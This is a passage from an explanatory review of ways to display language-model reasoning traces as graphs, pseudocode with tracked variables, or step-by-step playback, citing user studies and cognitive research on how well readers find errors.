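| Label sentences, eight categories (2025) | GPT-5 | 7,067 sentences | 86% correct |
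| Label steps in long traces (2026) | Gemini 3 Flash | 31 traces | F1 0.865 |
| Find links in long traces and name their type (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 traces | F1 0.646 |
| Link steps already supplied, short questions (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,417 questions | F1 0.994 |

The two results for long traces come from Lee and colleagues, and the last row comes from Liu and colleagues. Models make few mistakes in linking steps when they are given a few clean ones. When they had to find the steps as well, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the true links, GPT-5 81% and Llama-3.1-8B 34%. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that larger models identified over 90% of premises in written solutions to maths problems.

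Long traces are much harder. If missed and false links were equally common, an F1 of 0.646 would mean that about 35 of every 100 links in the graph had the wrong place or type, and that as many true links were missing. The score slightly understates accuracy for simple diagrams, because it also requires the model to choose the right one of 14 link types. But a person had already cut the traces into pieces for the models, and a full conversion would add cutting errors. Lee and colleagues compared the cuts separately. Where model and human differed, the model had usually cut more finely, and they judged that this rarely changed the overall shape of the graph.

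Two people who annotated the links separately had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best model's agreement with the human annotations was 0.68, so ambiguity in the task does not explain the low score.

The links also depend on how researchers question the model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* uses Llama-3.1-8B to judge every pair of steps. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried judging pairs, the models marked too many steps as premises. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the length of the trace. Lee and colleagues' QwQ-32B traces on competition maths average about 456 steps, which makes more than 100,000 pairs per trace. They instead asked the model once per step which earlier steps that step used. Even so, converting 1,260 traces cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 each.

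The same system scored higher, 0.869 for links, in a different test. One person corrected the model's output for 30 traces, and Lee and colleagues scored the original output against the corrected version. They expect the score would be lower against annotations made from scratch. Reviewers and readers who are given a finished graph can easily accept a link because it looks plausible.

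## Reasoning drawn as a graph

Once software has a list of steps and the links between them, it can draw the reasoning as *nodes*, usually boxes or circles, joined by lines called *edges*. Designers drew models' text this way before reasoning models arrived. Graphologue, a 2023 system by Jiang, Rayan and colleagues, turned a chatbot's finished answer into an interactive diagram, and Felder and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their work on traces. Newer tools draw the reasoning itself, but they differ in what the nodes and edges represent.

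### What the boxes and lines stand for

In iGraph, the graph format that Zhou and colleagues built for their experiment, a node is a value, which can be a number from the question, an intermediate result or the final answer. An edge is the operation that turns one value into the next. Their project page shows the correct bathroom calculation as five boxes. Lines marked "÷12" run from 60 inches to 5 feet and from 120 inches to 10 feet, and two lines marked "×" meet at 50 square feet. Writing the operation on the line works well here, but it would work less well for subtraction, because two lines marked "−" don't show which number to subtract from the other.

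Mukherjee and colleagues make each node a whole step and draw an edge to it from every earlier step it uses. This method also works for reasoning without arithmetic.

ReasonGraph, by Li and colleagues, draws an ordinary chain of thought as a single line of boxes. It can also draw methods in which a model proposes several ways to continue and then picks one. In its picture of *beam search*, each box is a candidate step with a score, and every level branches the same number of ways. Darker boxes mark the chosen path, which has the highest total score. *Tree-of-Thoughts* looks similar, but the number of branches varies. *Self-consistency* appears as several separate attempts, side by side, that lead to one answer chosen by majority vote.

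Two other tools work at a coarser level. *ReasoningLens* (2026) groups a long trace into large blocks, and *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, which breaks a trace into a tree of topics that the user can edit.

| Display | A box is | A line means |
|---|---|---|
| iGraph | A value | This operation turns one value into the next |
| Mukherjee and colleagues' graphs | A step | The later step uses the earlier one |
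| ReasonGraph, beam search | A candidate step with a score | This candidate continues that one |
| ReasoningLens | A block of the trace | The model moved on, backtracked or checked |
| Hippo | A topic | The smaller topic belongs to the larger one |

These differences affect what a reader should check. In iGraph, where two lines meet at the area, the calculation needs both values, so an error in either one makes the answer wrong. Side-by-side boxes in a beam search are alternatives, so an error on a rejected path doesn't affect the answer. A reader who confuses the two kinds of drawing could spend a long time checking rejected paths.

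### Following an error through the graph

A graph of dependencies is a *directed acyclic graph*. "Directed" means that each line has an arrow, here from a value to whatever uses it. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A trace meets this condition if each step links only to earlier text. When a model corrects an earlier value, the correction is a new node, and later steps should link to it instead of the old one.

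The arrows also partly fix the reading order. A reader can take the nodes in any order that puts each one after everything it uses. In the bathroom problem, a reader can start with the width, start with the length, or alternate between them. The paragraph version has to present these steps in a single order.

To check a result, the reader needs its *ancestors*, meaning all the earlier nodes on which it depends, directly or through other nodes. If P(v) is the set of nodes that v uses directly, then

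ancestors(v) = P(v), together with the ancestors of every node in P(v)

The flawed bathroom calculation looks like this as a graph:

```
10 tiles × 6 in = 60 in    ── ÷12 ──▶   5 ft  ──┐

× ──▶  60 sq ft
20 tiles × 6 in = 120 in   ── ÷12 ──▶  12 ft  ──┘
```

A reader who doubts the answer can work backwards. Five times 12 is 60, so the last step is correct and any error must be further left. The upper row is also correct, since 60 ÷ 12 is 5. On the lower row, 120 ÷ 12 is 10, but the box contains 12. The arrows leading out of that box show which later steps the bad conversion affected.

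| Value | Uses | After the reader finds the bad conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Width, 60 in | 10 tiles, 6 in | Safe |
| Length, 120 in | 20 tiles, 6 in | Safe |
| Width, 5 ft | 60 in, 12 in per foot | Safe |
| Length, 12 ft | 120 in, 12 in per foot | Wrong, should be 10 ft |
| Area, 60 sq ft | 5 ft, 12 ft | Recompute, 50 sq ft |

A "safe" value cannot have been affected by this error, but it could still contain another mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues call the bad conversion a *native error*. They call the area an *accumulation error* because the multiplication is right but one of its inputs is wrong. Their software checks each step against its premises alone, then follows the links to find accumulation errors. Language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately this way than when they were given the whole chain to judge each step.

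The graph doesn't reduce the number of sums to check in the bathroom problem, because the answer depends on every value, but it can in a long trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that links the steps of a trace and marks suspected errors in red. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step calculation with a wrong answer. She clicked on the answer and followed the red path back to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit.

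All of this relies on the links being right, and converters make many mistakes with links in long traces. If the line from "12 ft" to the area were missing, the area would look safe.

### What iGraph puts on the screen

Zhou and colleagues give each iGraph page two panels. The left panel shows the question, followed by a short summary of the quantities. The right panel shows the graph, which runs from left to right, with supporting text underneath. Each variable has its own colour throughout the question, the summary and the explanation. Buttons let the reader play or pause the reasoning and move one step forward or back. The reader can also drag the boxes.

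The bathroom error would be fairly easy to spot on this screen. A line marked "÷12" would run from "120 in" to "12 ft", putting all three numbers in the faulty division next to each other.

iGraph is much more than a graph, though. It has colour, a summary, playback and a written explanation, and a reader who finds the boxes confusing can fall back on the text. iGraph's users did better than readers of plain text in the team's experiment, but that result cannot show how much the boxes and lines contributed.

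### When a diagram saves work

The classic account of why diagrams help is Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They observe that a diagram and a text can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use. They divide that work into *search* (finding the relevant facts), *recognition* (noticing that the facts fit a rule the reader knows) and *inference* (applying the rule to get something new).

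Larkin and Simon's first example has two weights hanging from a system of ropes and three pulleys. The task is to find the ratio of the weights when nothing moves. The solution takes seven inferences, such as "this rope carries 1 unit, so the other end of the same rope carries 1 unit too", and ends with a ratio of 5. They wrote the problem as a list of 25 facts and counted 138 items that a simple reader would have to examine when scanning the list in order.

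The last step required the most searching, through 31 items. The second weight hangs from two ropes, one of which the description mentioned much earlier, and the reader also has to make sure that no third rope supports it. Ruling out a third rope in a list means going through every item, whereas a reader with a diagram can look at the weight and see only two ropes. Larkin and Simon estimate that the diagram's reader never has more than two neighbouring places to look next, and that the few wrong choices fail immediately.

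The count of 138 comes from a model of a reader, and people don't scan so mechanically. Still, Larkin and Simon mention that everyone they had seen attempt the problem drew it.

The diagram reduced search but not the number of inferences, which was seven either way. In a second example, from geometry, a diagram also made recognition much easier, because drawing the lines reveals pairs of matching angles that the text never mentions.

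For reasoning traces, this suggests that a graph will help a reader find the length in inches when the model calculated it three pages earlier. It should help even more with questions like the one about the third rope, because a reader can check whether anything else uses the wrong number by looking at the lines leaving one box instead of reading the whole text. The reader still has to do the division, and a graph won't help with an error that takes specialist knowledge to see.

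Larkin and Simon add that a diagram helps only if it groups the things a reader will use together, which a careless layout may fail to do, and if the reader knows how to use that kind of diagram. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may be behaving sensibly, since a diagram is nearly useless to someone who hasn't learned to draw conclusions from it.

### Crossings, density and lost wording

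The pulley diagram works because each rope is next to the things it touches. Reasoning has no natural layout of this kind. If ten later steps use one value, they can't all be drawn next to it, so the reader has to follow long lines across the page.

A graph with too many links cannot be drawn without some of them crossing. The limit, a result from graph theory, is 3n − 6 links for n steps, where n is at least 3, so a graph of 50 steps can have at most 144 links without a crossing. If each step uses more than three earlier ones on average, every layout has crossings. Crossings usually appear with fewer links when the layout must also run from left to right.

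*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020) tested how large a node-link diagram can get before people struggle. Participants looked for the shortest path between two nodes in diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes, while sensors recorded their brain activity. They had significant difficulty above 50 nodes when the diagram was dense, and above 100 even when it was sparse. Mental effort rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had given up.

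These limits may be too strict for reasoning graphs, because following arrows back from an answer is easier than finding the shortest path. Better figures are hard to find. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on graph diagrams, found that researchers rarely test the limits directly and tend to use sizes they already assume are usable.

Real traces often exceed these sizes. Chen and colleagues counted the sentences that made a checkable claim in 13 traces. Eleven traces had more than 50 such sentences, and five had more than 100. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but a common complaint was that the links were tangled. One said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison.

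Marking errors on a graph can also mislead readers when the marks are wrong. ReasonDiag's detector finds about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only about 31% of the sentences it flags are faulty. When it wrongly flags an early step, it often flags many later ones too, and Chen and colleagues attribute 44% of its false alarms to this. The reader then sees a red path running through sound reasoning, but can trace it back to the first flagged step, and checking that step can clear the rest.

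A box also has little room for words, so important wording can be lost. Another ReasonDiag user examined DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about the 1977 New York Yankees. The model first gave a statistic with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then later repeated it as fact without having looked anything up. In a graph of values, the two statements would look the same. The user noticed the change only because ReasonDiag also showed him the original text.

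### Trees and text in an experiment on proofs

Logicians drew proofs as diagrams long before anyone drew AI reasoning that way. *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026) notes that software for displaying proofs usually shows trees or directed acyclic graphs. Proofs are a good test of the format because every line follows from earlier ones, and a reader has to see which ones.

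*In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) compared proofs drawn as trees with the same proofs written as text. Each format had a static and an interactive version. In the interactive tree, the reader started with the conclusion and clicked to reveal its premises. In the interactive text, the reader started with the first sentence, revealed the rest in order, and could click any sentence to highlight its premises.

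The 173 participants each read four proofs, one in each condition, and the pairing of proofs with conditions varied between groups. The proofs used invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. Participants answered three questions after each proof, such as which statement could replace a given step or which parts of a summary were wrong.

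People did badly in every condition. The average score was 2.36 out of 12. The team found no significant difference between the formats in a combined test of scores and ratings of how understandable the proofs were (p = 0.206). Making the proofs interactive didn't help either, although the team had expected it to.

At the end, participants ranked the four versions by how easy they were to understand. Both the interactive and the static tree ranked significantly above static text, and the interactive tree also ranked above interactive text, but the differences were small. As in the meal photograph study by Buçinca and colleagues, people's preferences poorly predicted how well they did.

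The team suspected that the best format would depend on the reader's reasoning ability, so everyone also took a 16-question test of it. Ability predicted scores, with people in the upper half averaging 2.87 and those in the lower half 1.9, but neither half did significantly better with one format than another. The preference for trees was statistically significant among the 83 people in the upper half (p = 0.005) but not among the 90 in the lower half (p = 0.082). Those two results are not far apart, and a difference in significance doesn't establish that the groups' preferences differ.

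This is weaker evidence against graphs than it first appears. Scores were so close to zero that any benefit from a format would have been hard to detect, as Alrabbaa and colleagues acknowledge. About 61% of the participants had never worked with propositional logic, and 15 people wrote that the tasks were hard.

The text version was also unusually helpful, because the team wrote it by hand and repeated any statement that had last appeared more than two lines earlier. Readers rarely had to search for a premise, and on Larkin and Simon's account, search is where a diagram should save the most work. A raw reasoning trace gives readers no such help. The tasks differed too, since nobody in the experiment had to find a mistake in the proof itself.

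### Why ReTrace dropped its node-link view

Felder and colleagues began with three prototypes for displaying traces from DeepSeek-R1: a node-link diagram, a set of nested blocks, and a timeline that ran from left to right. The four experts who tested the raw trace, three in machine learning and one in visualisation, also did a set of tasks with each prototype and then gave interviews.

Three of the four experts stressed that they needed to see immediately what came next. The timeline and the nested blocks made this obvious, but the node-link diagram did not. One expert liked the diagram's arrows, but the others preferred the alternatives. The team concluded that for dense traces the diagram had no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom, because its lines crossed and readers had to search the page. They left it out of their main study.

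The team published no scores for the node-link prototype, and its decision concerns only one kind of graph. The nodes were phases of the trace, such as "initial solution" and "final decision", and phases mostly follow one another in a line. Felder and colleagues say that traces rarely branch. Drawing a sequence as a network adds arrows and removes the obvious reading order, so it is not surprising that the experts saw little point in it. A graph of values, like iGraph's, can show that the area depends on two separate calculations, which a timeline can't.

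### Problems that suit a graph

Whether a graph helps probably depends as much on the structure of the reasoning as on its length. If each step uses only the one before, the graph is a list with arrows. A graph becomes useful when a step combines the results of separate calculations, or when several later steps use the same value. In a builder's estimate, for example, one hourly rate may be used to calculate the cost of the plumbing, the tiling and the painting. If the rate is wrong, a reader can follow the lines from its box to every figure that needs correcting, while a reader of the text has to look for them one by one.

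Very small problems gain little from a graph. The bathroom calculation fits in four sentences, and each value appears close to where the model uses it, so a paragraph that wrote out each division might work just as well. Zhou and colleagues used solutions that were nearly as short, with four to seven steps. A graph should save readers more searching as the reasoning gets longer, until the lines become too tangled to follow. Based on the path-finding experiment, that could happen at around 50 nodes in a dense graph, though the limit might be much higher or lower for a different task.

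For longer traces, a designer can draw just part of the graph, such as the steps the final answer depends on, directly or indirectly. In the Yankees example, there were surprisingly few of these. This view leaves out anything the model wrote but didn't use, such as its facts about Roy White, another player whom it never finished comparing.

Graphs also suit content that fits in a box, such as a quantity with its unit or a short logical statement. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on mathematics and factual questions, and caution that it may not carry over to legal argument, where people can disagree about what counts as an error. Legal arguments also depend on qualifications like "in most cases" and "unless the contract provides otherwise", which are the first words people cut to make a sentence fit in a box.

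## Reasoning shown as code with tracked variables

Program traces, which show reasoning as lines of code, began as a way to improve models' answers. In 2022 a model could often set up a word problem correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had models write their solution as a short Python program and left the calculations to an interpreter, the software that runs Python. They point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 of them all right. A program can repeat an addition 50 times in a few lines, and the interpreter will do each one correctly.

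Writing reasoning as programs raised the average accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, from 57% to 69% across seven sets of questions. The gain was largest on company accounts, where the figures run into the millions. GPT-4 had less room to improve on the GSM8K word problems, where programs raised its accuracy from 92% to 97%.

Descriptive variable names helped the model too. When the team replaced names like `interest_rate` with a, b and c, Codex's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72% to 60%. Models working without examples sometimes put their reasoning in comments instead of in the program, so the team made the "#" sign that opens a comment less likely to appear.

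Zhou and colleagues later adopted the format to show reasoning to people, and they put the comments back. They credit the original work with showing that programs make reasoning easier to interpret, but the original experiments measured answer accuracy, not how well people understood the programs.

### The iPoT screen

Zhou and colleagues call their version interactive Program-of-Thought, or iPoT. It uses pseudocode, which looks like code but is written for people and doesn't have to run. Each reasoning step has one line and a comment, and a panel of variables updates as the reader moves through the lines. The question, summary and colours are the same as in iGraph, their graph format.

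The buttons imitate a *debugger*, a tool that lets programmers run a program one line at a time and look at its variables. But iPoT shows all its lines from the start, whereas the team's other interactive formats reveal one step at a time. That may be why iPoT's users rated its step-by-step presentation low, although they judged more traces correctly than readers of plain text did.

The bathroom calculation looks like this, in a shortened form of the pseudocode on Zhou and colleagues' project page, with the values added:

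```
LINE                               VALUE AFTER THE LINE
tile_in   = 6                      tile_in   = 6
width_in  = 10 × tile_in           width_in  = 60
length_in = 20 × tile_in           length_in = 120
width_ft  = width_in / 12          width_ft  = 5
length_ft = length_in / 12         length_ft = 10
area      = width_ft × length_ft   area      = 50
```

Like arrows in a graph, the variable names show which earlier values each line uses. They also distinguish the two meanings of 12 in the flawed paragraph. But finding every later use of a value is slower than in a graph, because the reader has to scan the lines for its name.

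### Displayed code and executed code

The same six lines can be a picture of a program or a program that a computer runs. The difference shows up as soon as the reasoning contains a mistake. In the flawed version of the bathroom calculation, the model converts 120 inches to 12 feet:

| Line | Value in the flawed trace | Value if a computer runs the line |
|---|---|---|
| `length_in = 20 × tile_in` | 120 | 120 |
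| `length_ft = length_in / 12` | 12 | 10 |
| `area = width_ft × length_ft` | 60 | 50 |

If the pseudocode is displayed but not run, it can show `length_ft = 12` next to the line that contradicts it, and the reader has to do the division to notice the error. An interpreter would compute 10, regardless of what the model wrote.

iPoT's values must come from the written solution and not from an interpreter. Zhou and colleagues planted calculation errors in some of their traces, and a page that really computed each line would have corrected them before anyone could look for them. This makes the debugger-style buttons slightly treacherous. In a real debugger the values are what the program computed, so a reader who programs may see no reason to check them.

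Running the code saves the reader from doing the arithmetic, the kind of saving Fok and Weld say an explanation needs to offer. But it also replaces the model's values on the screen with the computed ones. A reader who sees 10 and 50 has the right answer but can't tell that the model got 12 and 60, which would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next answer. A display could show both sets of values and mark the lines where they differ.

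### What running cannot catch

Suppose the model had written the last line as `area = width_ft + length_ft`. Python would run it without an error and give 15, because the variables are just the numbers 5 and 10. The program would also run if the model had copied the tile size as 8 inches or multiplied the width by itself. An interpreter stops for a misspelled name or a division by zero, but it has no access to the question.

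Errors like these make up most of those that remain when a computer does the arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 of their method's answers to questions about financial reports that had been counted as wrong. In 47% the program used a wrong value, in 33% the logic was wrong, and 15% had both errors. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct.

Readers can rerun executable code with different numbers, which they can't do with a paragraph. A floor two tiles wide and two tiles long measures one foot by one foot, so its area should be 1 square foot. The version that adds gives 2. Choosing a test like that takes some skill, because many inputs give an answer that looks plausible.

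### How well programmers check code

Programmers, the obvious audience for a program trace, are poor at judging some kinds of code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 people who knew Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an *assertion*, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. They had to say whether each assertion was correct.

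Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a balanced accuracy of about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common. Its incorrect assertion failed only if the first list contained a repeated item, so running it on an ordinary pair of lists would not have revealed the mistake. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the mistake.

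Each assertion combines several conditions in a line or two, so it is harder to read than a line of iPoT. In an exploratory analysis, Kaufman and colleagues found that people judged assertions containing an arithmetic equality correctly more often than others, which suggests that simple arithmetic is easier to judge.

Their results on comments are more directly relevant to iPoT, which puts a comment beside every line. Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they described the assertion exactly. People who read comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were less accurate than people who read exact comments, and more confident than people who saw no comment. An iPoT comment such as "convert the length to feet" is accurate but doesn't show that the division is wrong.

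Comments may help readers follow code more than they help them check it. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers using it answered 90% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65% for those using a chatbot in the same editor. The questions were about what the code did, and a reader can know that without noticing that it does the wrong thing.

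Software can also prove the assertions before anyone reads them. *Viverra* (2026) describes a system that does this for C programs written by a model. Crowd workers who saw the proved assertions answered questions about the programs faster and more accurately. But each question was about a fact stated in one of the assertions, so these workers could see the answer in another form.

Programmers who have time to work on code do more than read it. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people repair faulty queries in SQL, the standard database query language. Thirteen of them made up concrete inputs and traced what the query would return, and nine altered the query to see intermediate results. They were doing by hand roughly what a variable panel does, which is a good argument for giving readers one.

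The tasks were still hard. Participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what the query did and 1.3 minutes fixing it, and 24 of the 37 repairs they finished were correct. Most had ChatGPT to help. They later answered 17 of 28 questions about the queries correctly. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports a similar gap among programmers using GitHub Copilot, who worked faster without understanding the code better. Those who kept checking the generated code understood more, but they may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

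### Checking code without being able to read it

Many people who ask a model to analyse data cannot read the program it writes. The usual solution is to hide the code and describe it in words. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. The participants read plain-language accounts of eight analyses of a television maker's sales. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

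They found some flaws, most of them technical, but many were noticed by only one person. Everyone missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision, including several that took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, when asked to maximise sales, the AI left out the option of spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody objected.

The team suspected that paragraphs made the AI's decisions hard to see, so in a second survey they put the steps under separate headings. A larger share of people then noticed one flaw: the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the paragraph version, compared with eight of nine when the steps were separated. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The groups were tiny, and the second survey used newly generated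 answers, so the layout was not the only change.

A program trace shows reasoning as separate steps. These seem to help when a mistake is obvious once someone looks at the right line, but they did little for mistakes that people had to think about.

### Showing results instead of raw code

A display can run a program and show what each step did to the data, a middle ground between raw code and a description in words. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) introduces Plan-of-SQLs, which does this for questions about tables. A model first writes a plan in plain language, in which each step may contain at most one condition, such as "select rows where opponents = 0". The model then translates the steps into SQL one at a time, and a database runs each on the table that the previous step produced. The reader sees the plain-language steps, each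 with its table. Yellow marks the rows and columns that the step used, and green marks the cells that met its condition.

The team left the SQL out of the display because it tended to overwhelm people in their user studies. Their 32 participants were all computer science students, so code may overwhelm other readers too.

The students read explanations without the system's answer and predicted whether it would call a statement about the table true or false. They were right 93.0% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs, 83.7% with a single raw SQL command, and 84.3% and 86.5% with two other systems that show intermediate steps. Each format received about 200 responses, and the students chose which format to use in each session, so the groups may have differed.

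Predicting an answer is also different from checking it, because a student who follows a faulty plan to its wrong conclusion has predicted correctly. Buçinca and colleagues' study with meal photographs showed that a prediction task can be a poor substitute for real use. Nguyen and colleagues tested checking, but only with language models as judges. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, judged 77% of answers correctly with Plan-of-SQLs and 55% with raw SQL.

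Because the database computes the answer from the displayed steps, the explanation normally shows how the system got its result. Nguyen and colleagues call this complete faithfulness, but if the SQL fails to run, a language model answers the question directly. This happened for 3% of questions in one test set and 14% in another. The display also doesn't show why the model chose that plan. Most of the system's errors came from the plan, which often left out a condition or put the steps in the wrong order.

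In *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could check an AI's data analysis. They first interviewed eight experienced users of ChatGPT's data analysis tool. Seven hardly ever opened the code while the model was writing it, and seven found it hard to check afterwards. One asked the model to "write code like a freshman". The team's tool, also called WaitGPT, turns the code into a diagram of tables and operations as the model writes it. It then runs the code line by line and shows the size of the table after each operation. Readers can open any table to see the data.

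Twelve postgraduates judged whether the code for ten tasks had errors. Each used the diagram for five tasks and commented code for the other five, and six people judged each task in each format.

| Mistake in the code | Correct judgements with the diagram | Correct judgements with commented code |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted on text values | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
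| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Kept duplicates, employee data | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Kept duplicates, flight data | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| None (four tasks) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Across the six faulty programs, people were right 24 times out of 36 with the diagram and 21 times with the code. The whole difference came from the sorting error, which was easy to spot in the data table. Yet ten of the twelve felt more confident in the results with the diagram, and they rated the work as much less demanding. A later tool, *ViseGPT* (2025), also draws data-preparation scripts as pictures. In a study of 18 people, participants were better at detecting and correcting problems with it.

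Omissions are hard to see in any of these displays. The code with the missing filter was supposed to list the ten best-paid current employees, but it included people on leave. A filter that the model never wrote doesn't appear in the diagram, the pseudocode or the variable panel. To notice that it's missing, a reader has to check that some part of the program meets each requirement in the question. Twelve of the 16 people Sullivan and colleagues watched did this without being asked, matching the request to the query piece by piece.

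## Reasoning played back one step at a time

Zhou and colleagues built a playback format called interactive Chain-of-Thought (iCoT), which shows the sentences of an ordinary written solution one step at a time.

### The iCoT screen

An iCoT page has the same two panels as iGraph, with the question and summary on the left, but its right panel shows only the current step.

The team gave its three interactive formats the same four features, each aimed at a particular nuisance of plain text:

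| Feature | What it should spare the reader |
|---|---|
| Question beside the explanation | Scrolling back to see what the question asked |
| Summary of the given quantities | Picking the numbers out of the question again |
| One colour per variable | Losing track of what a number refers to |
| One step at a time, with buttons (iPoT has only the buttons) | Facing the whole solution at once |

The summary makes copying errors easier to catch. If the model had used 8 inches for the tile size, the reader would see 6 inches in the left panel at the same time. But a model also writes the summary, so a mistake there would appear on every screen.

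iCoT's users judged more traces correctly than readers of plain text but, as with iGraph, the result doesn't separate the effects of the features. Zhou and colleagues logged every click, which could reveal how often people went back to an earlier step, but they published no results from the log.

### Clicking through the flawed calculation

The flawed bathroom calculation would take five screens. The tile size and the two tile counts stay in the left panel throughout.

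| Screen | Current step | What the reader needs from earlier screens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Width: 10 × 6 = 60 inches | Nothing |
| 2 | Length: 20 × 6 = 120 inches | Nothing |
| 3 | Width: 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet | The width was 60 inches |
| 4 | Length: 120 ÷ 12 = 12 feet | The length was 120 inches |
| 5 | Area: 5 × 12 = 60 square feet | The sides were 5 feet and 12 feet |

Playback works well on screen 4 because the wrong division is the only calculation in the right panel, and the reader has to press a button to leave it. In the paragraph, the same mistake shares a sentence with a correct conversion, and the reader can continue to the area without any effort. A reader who misses the error on screen 4 will probably miss it altogether, since the multiplication on screen 5 is correct.

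If the model had instead written on screen 4 that the length is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet, the division would be right but the step would be wrong, because 60 inches is the width. The reader could only know that by remembering screen 2 or going back to it. Colour might help, because a 60 in the width's colour would look out of place in a step about the length. But if the software chose the colour based on the faulty sentence, it would give the 60 the length's colour, and the step would look fine.

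Missing steps are even harder to notice. If the model never converted the length, it might multiply 5 by 120 and get 600. Playback would go straight from the width in feet to the area, with no screen for the missing conversion. Someone looking at the whole solution at once can notice that the model converted only one side.

Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine kinds of planted error. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats for missing steps or for any other single kind. This is a weak test, because each participant saw only one trace of each kind and each format had only about 31 participants. Only a difference of around 20 percentage points or more between two formats would have shown up.

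Clicking also takes time. Going back two screens in a five-step solution is easy, but the competition maths traces that Lee and colleagues converted into graphs averaged about 456 steps. At two seconds a screen, too fast to check anything, a reader would need about 15 minutes to reach the end. Moving from step 12 to step 300 to compare them would take 288 clicks, unless the display let the reader jump between steps.

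### Working memory and segments

A page full of reasoning can exceed a reader's *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at one time. Showing one step at a time reduces what the reader has to deal with, but the reader then has to remember earlier steps or go back to them. Playback should therefore help most when each step needs little from earlier ones, and least when a step combines results from several places, which is when a graph is most useful.

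Research on teaching offers some support for pacing. People learn more from a multimedia lesson when it comes in meaningful pieces that they start themselves than when it runs without a break, a finding called the *segmenting effect*. Researchers who pooled 88 comparisons found small to medium gains in how much learners remembered and how well they applied it to new problems. Learners also found the segmented lessons less demanding, though they spent longer on them.

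An earlier review of ten comparisons found a larger gain on new problems, with a median of 0.79 standard deviations. A gain of that size would put the average learner with segments ahead of about 79% of those without, but the estimate may be too optimistic. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* combined 591 effects, covering many ways of improving a lesson, and found an average of 0.37. The effects also became slightly smaller over the years.

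A bigger problem with applying these results to reasoning traces is that most of this research makes its comparison with a lesson that keeps playing whether or not the learner has understood the last part. Someone reading a paragraph can already stop at any sentence or reread the previous one, so a "next" button gives them much less new control than it gives someone watching a narrated animation. The experiments also tested what people learned, whereas someone checking a trace has to find out whether it is wrong.

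Dividing a lesson into segments seems to improve memory of it more for people who already know the subject. This suggests that segmenting doesn't mainly help struggling readers, so designers have little reason to reserve playback for beginners.

### What animation research adds

Playback, like animation, uses time to show order. *Animation* (Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt, 2002) reviews experiments on whether moving pictures are better than still ones at teaching people how complex systems work. Under the review's *congruence principle*, the structure of a display should match the structure of the idea it conveys. Movement matches change, so in theory moving pictures should teach better.

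Many studies found that animation had no benefit over still pictures. When animation did help, it usually came with information or controls that the still pictures lacked. In one study of Pythagoras' theorem, pupils who watched squares shear and rotate smoothly did better than pupils who saw the main stages as separate pictures. But the smooth version also showed the small movements in between, which the other pupils had to work out for themselves.

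Tversky and colleagues explain the failures with a second rule, the *apprehension principle*: people must be able to perceive and understand a display accurately. Movement is often too fast for that. Painters drew the legs of galloping horses wrongly for generations, until photographs showed their actual positions. People also tend to think of a continuous event as a series of separate steps, so smooth motion may not match how they think of the event, even when it is slow enough to follow.

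iCoT avoids both difficulties, since its steps are already separate and stay on the screen until the reader clicks. But it gives up something that Tversky and colleagues value in still pictures. Assembly instructions print each stage in its own frame, and the frames stay side by side, so a reader can compare any two and return to either. With one step on the screen, the reader has to compare the current step with a memory. A numbered list would keep the separate steps without this cost, as would iPoT.

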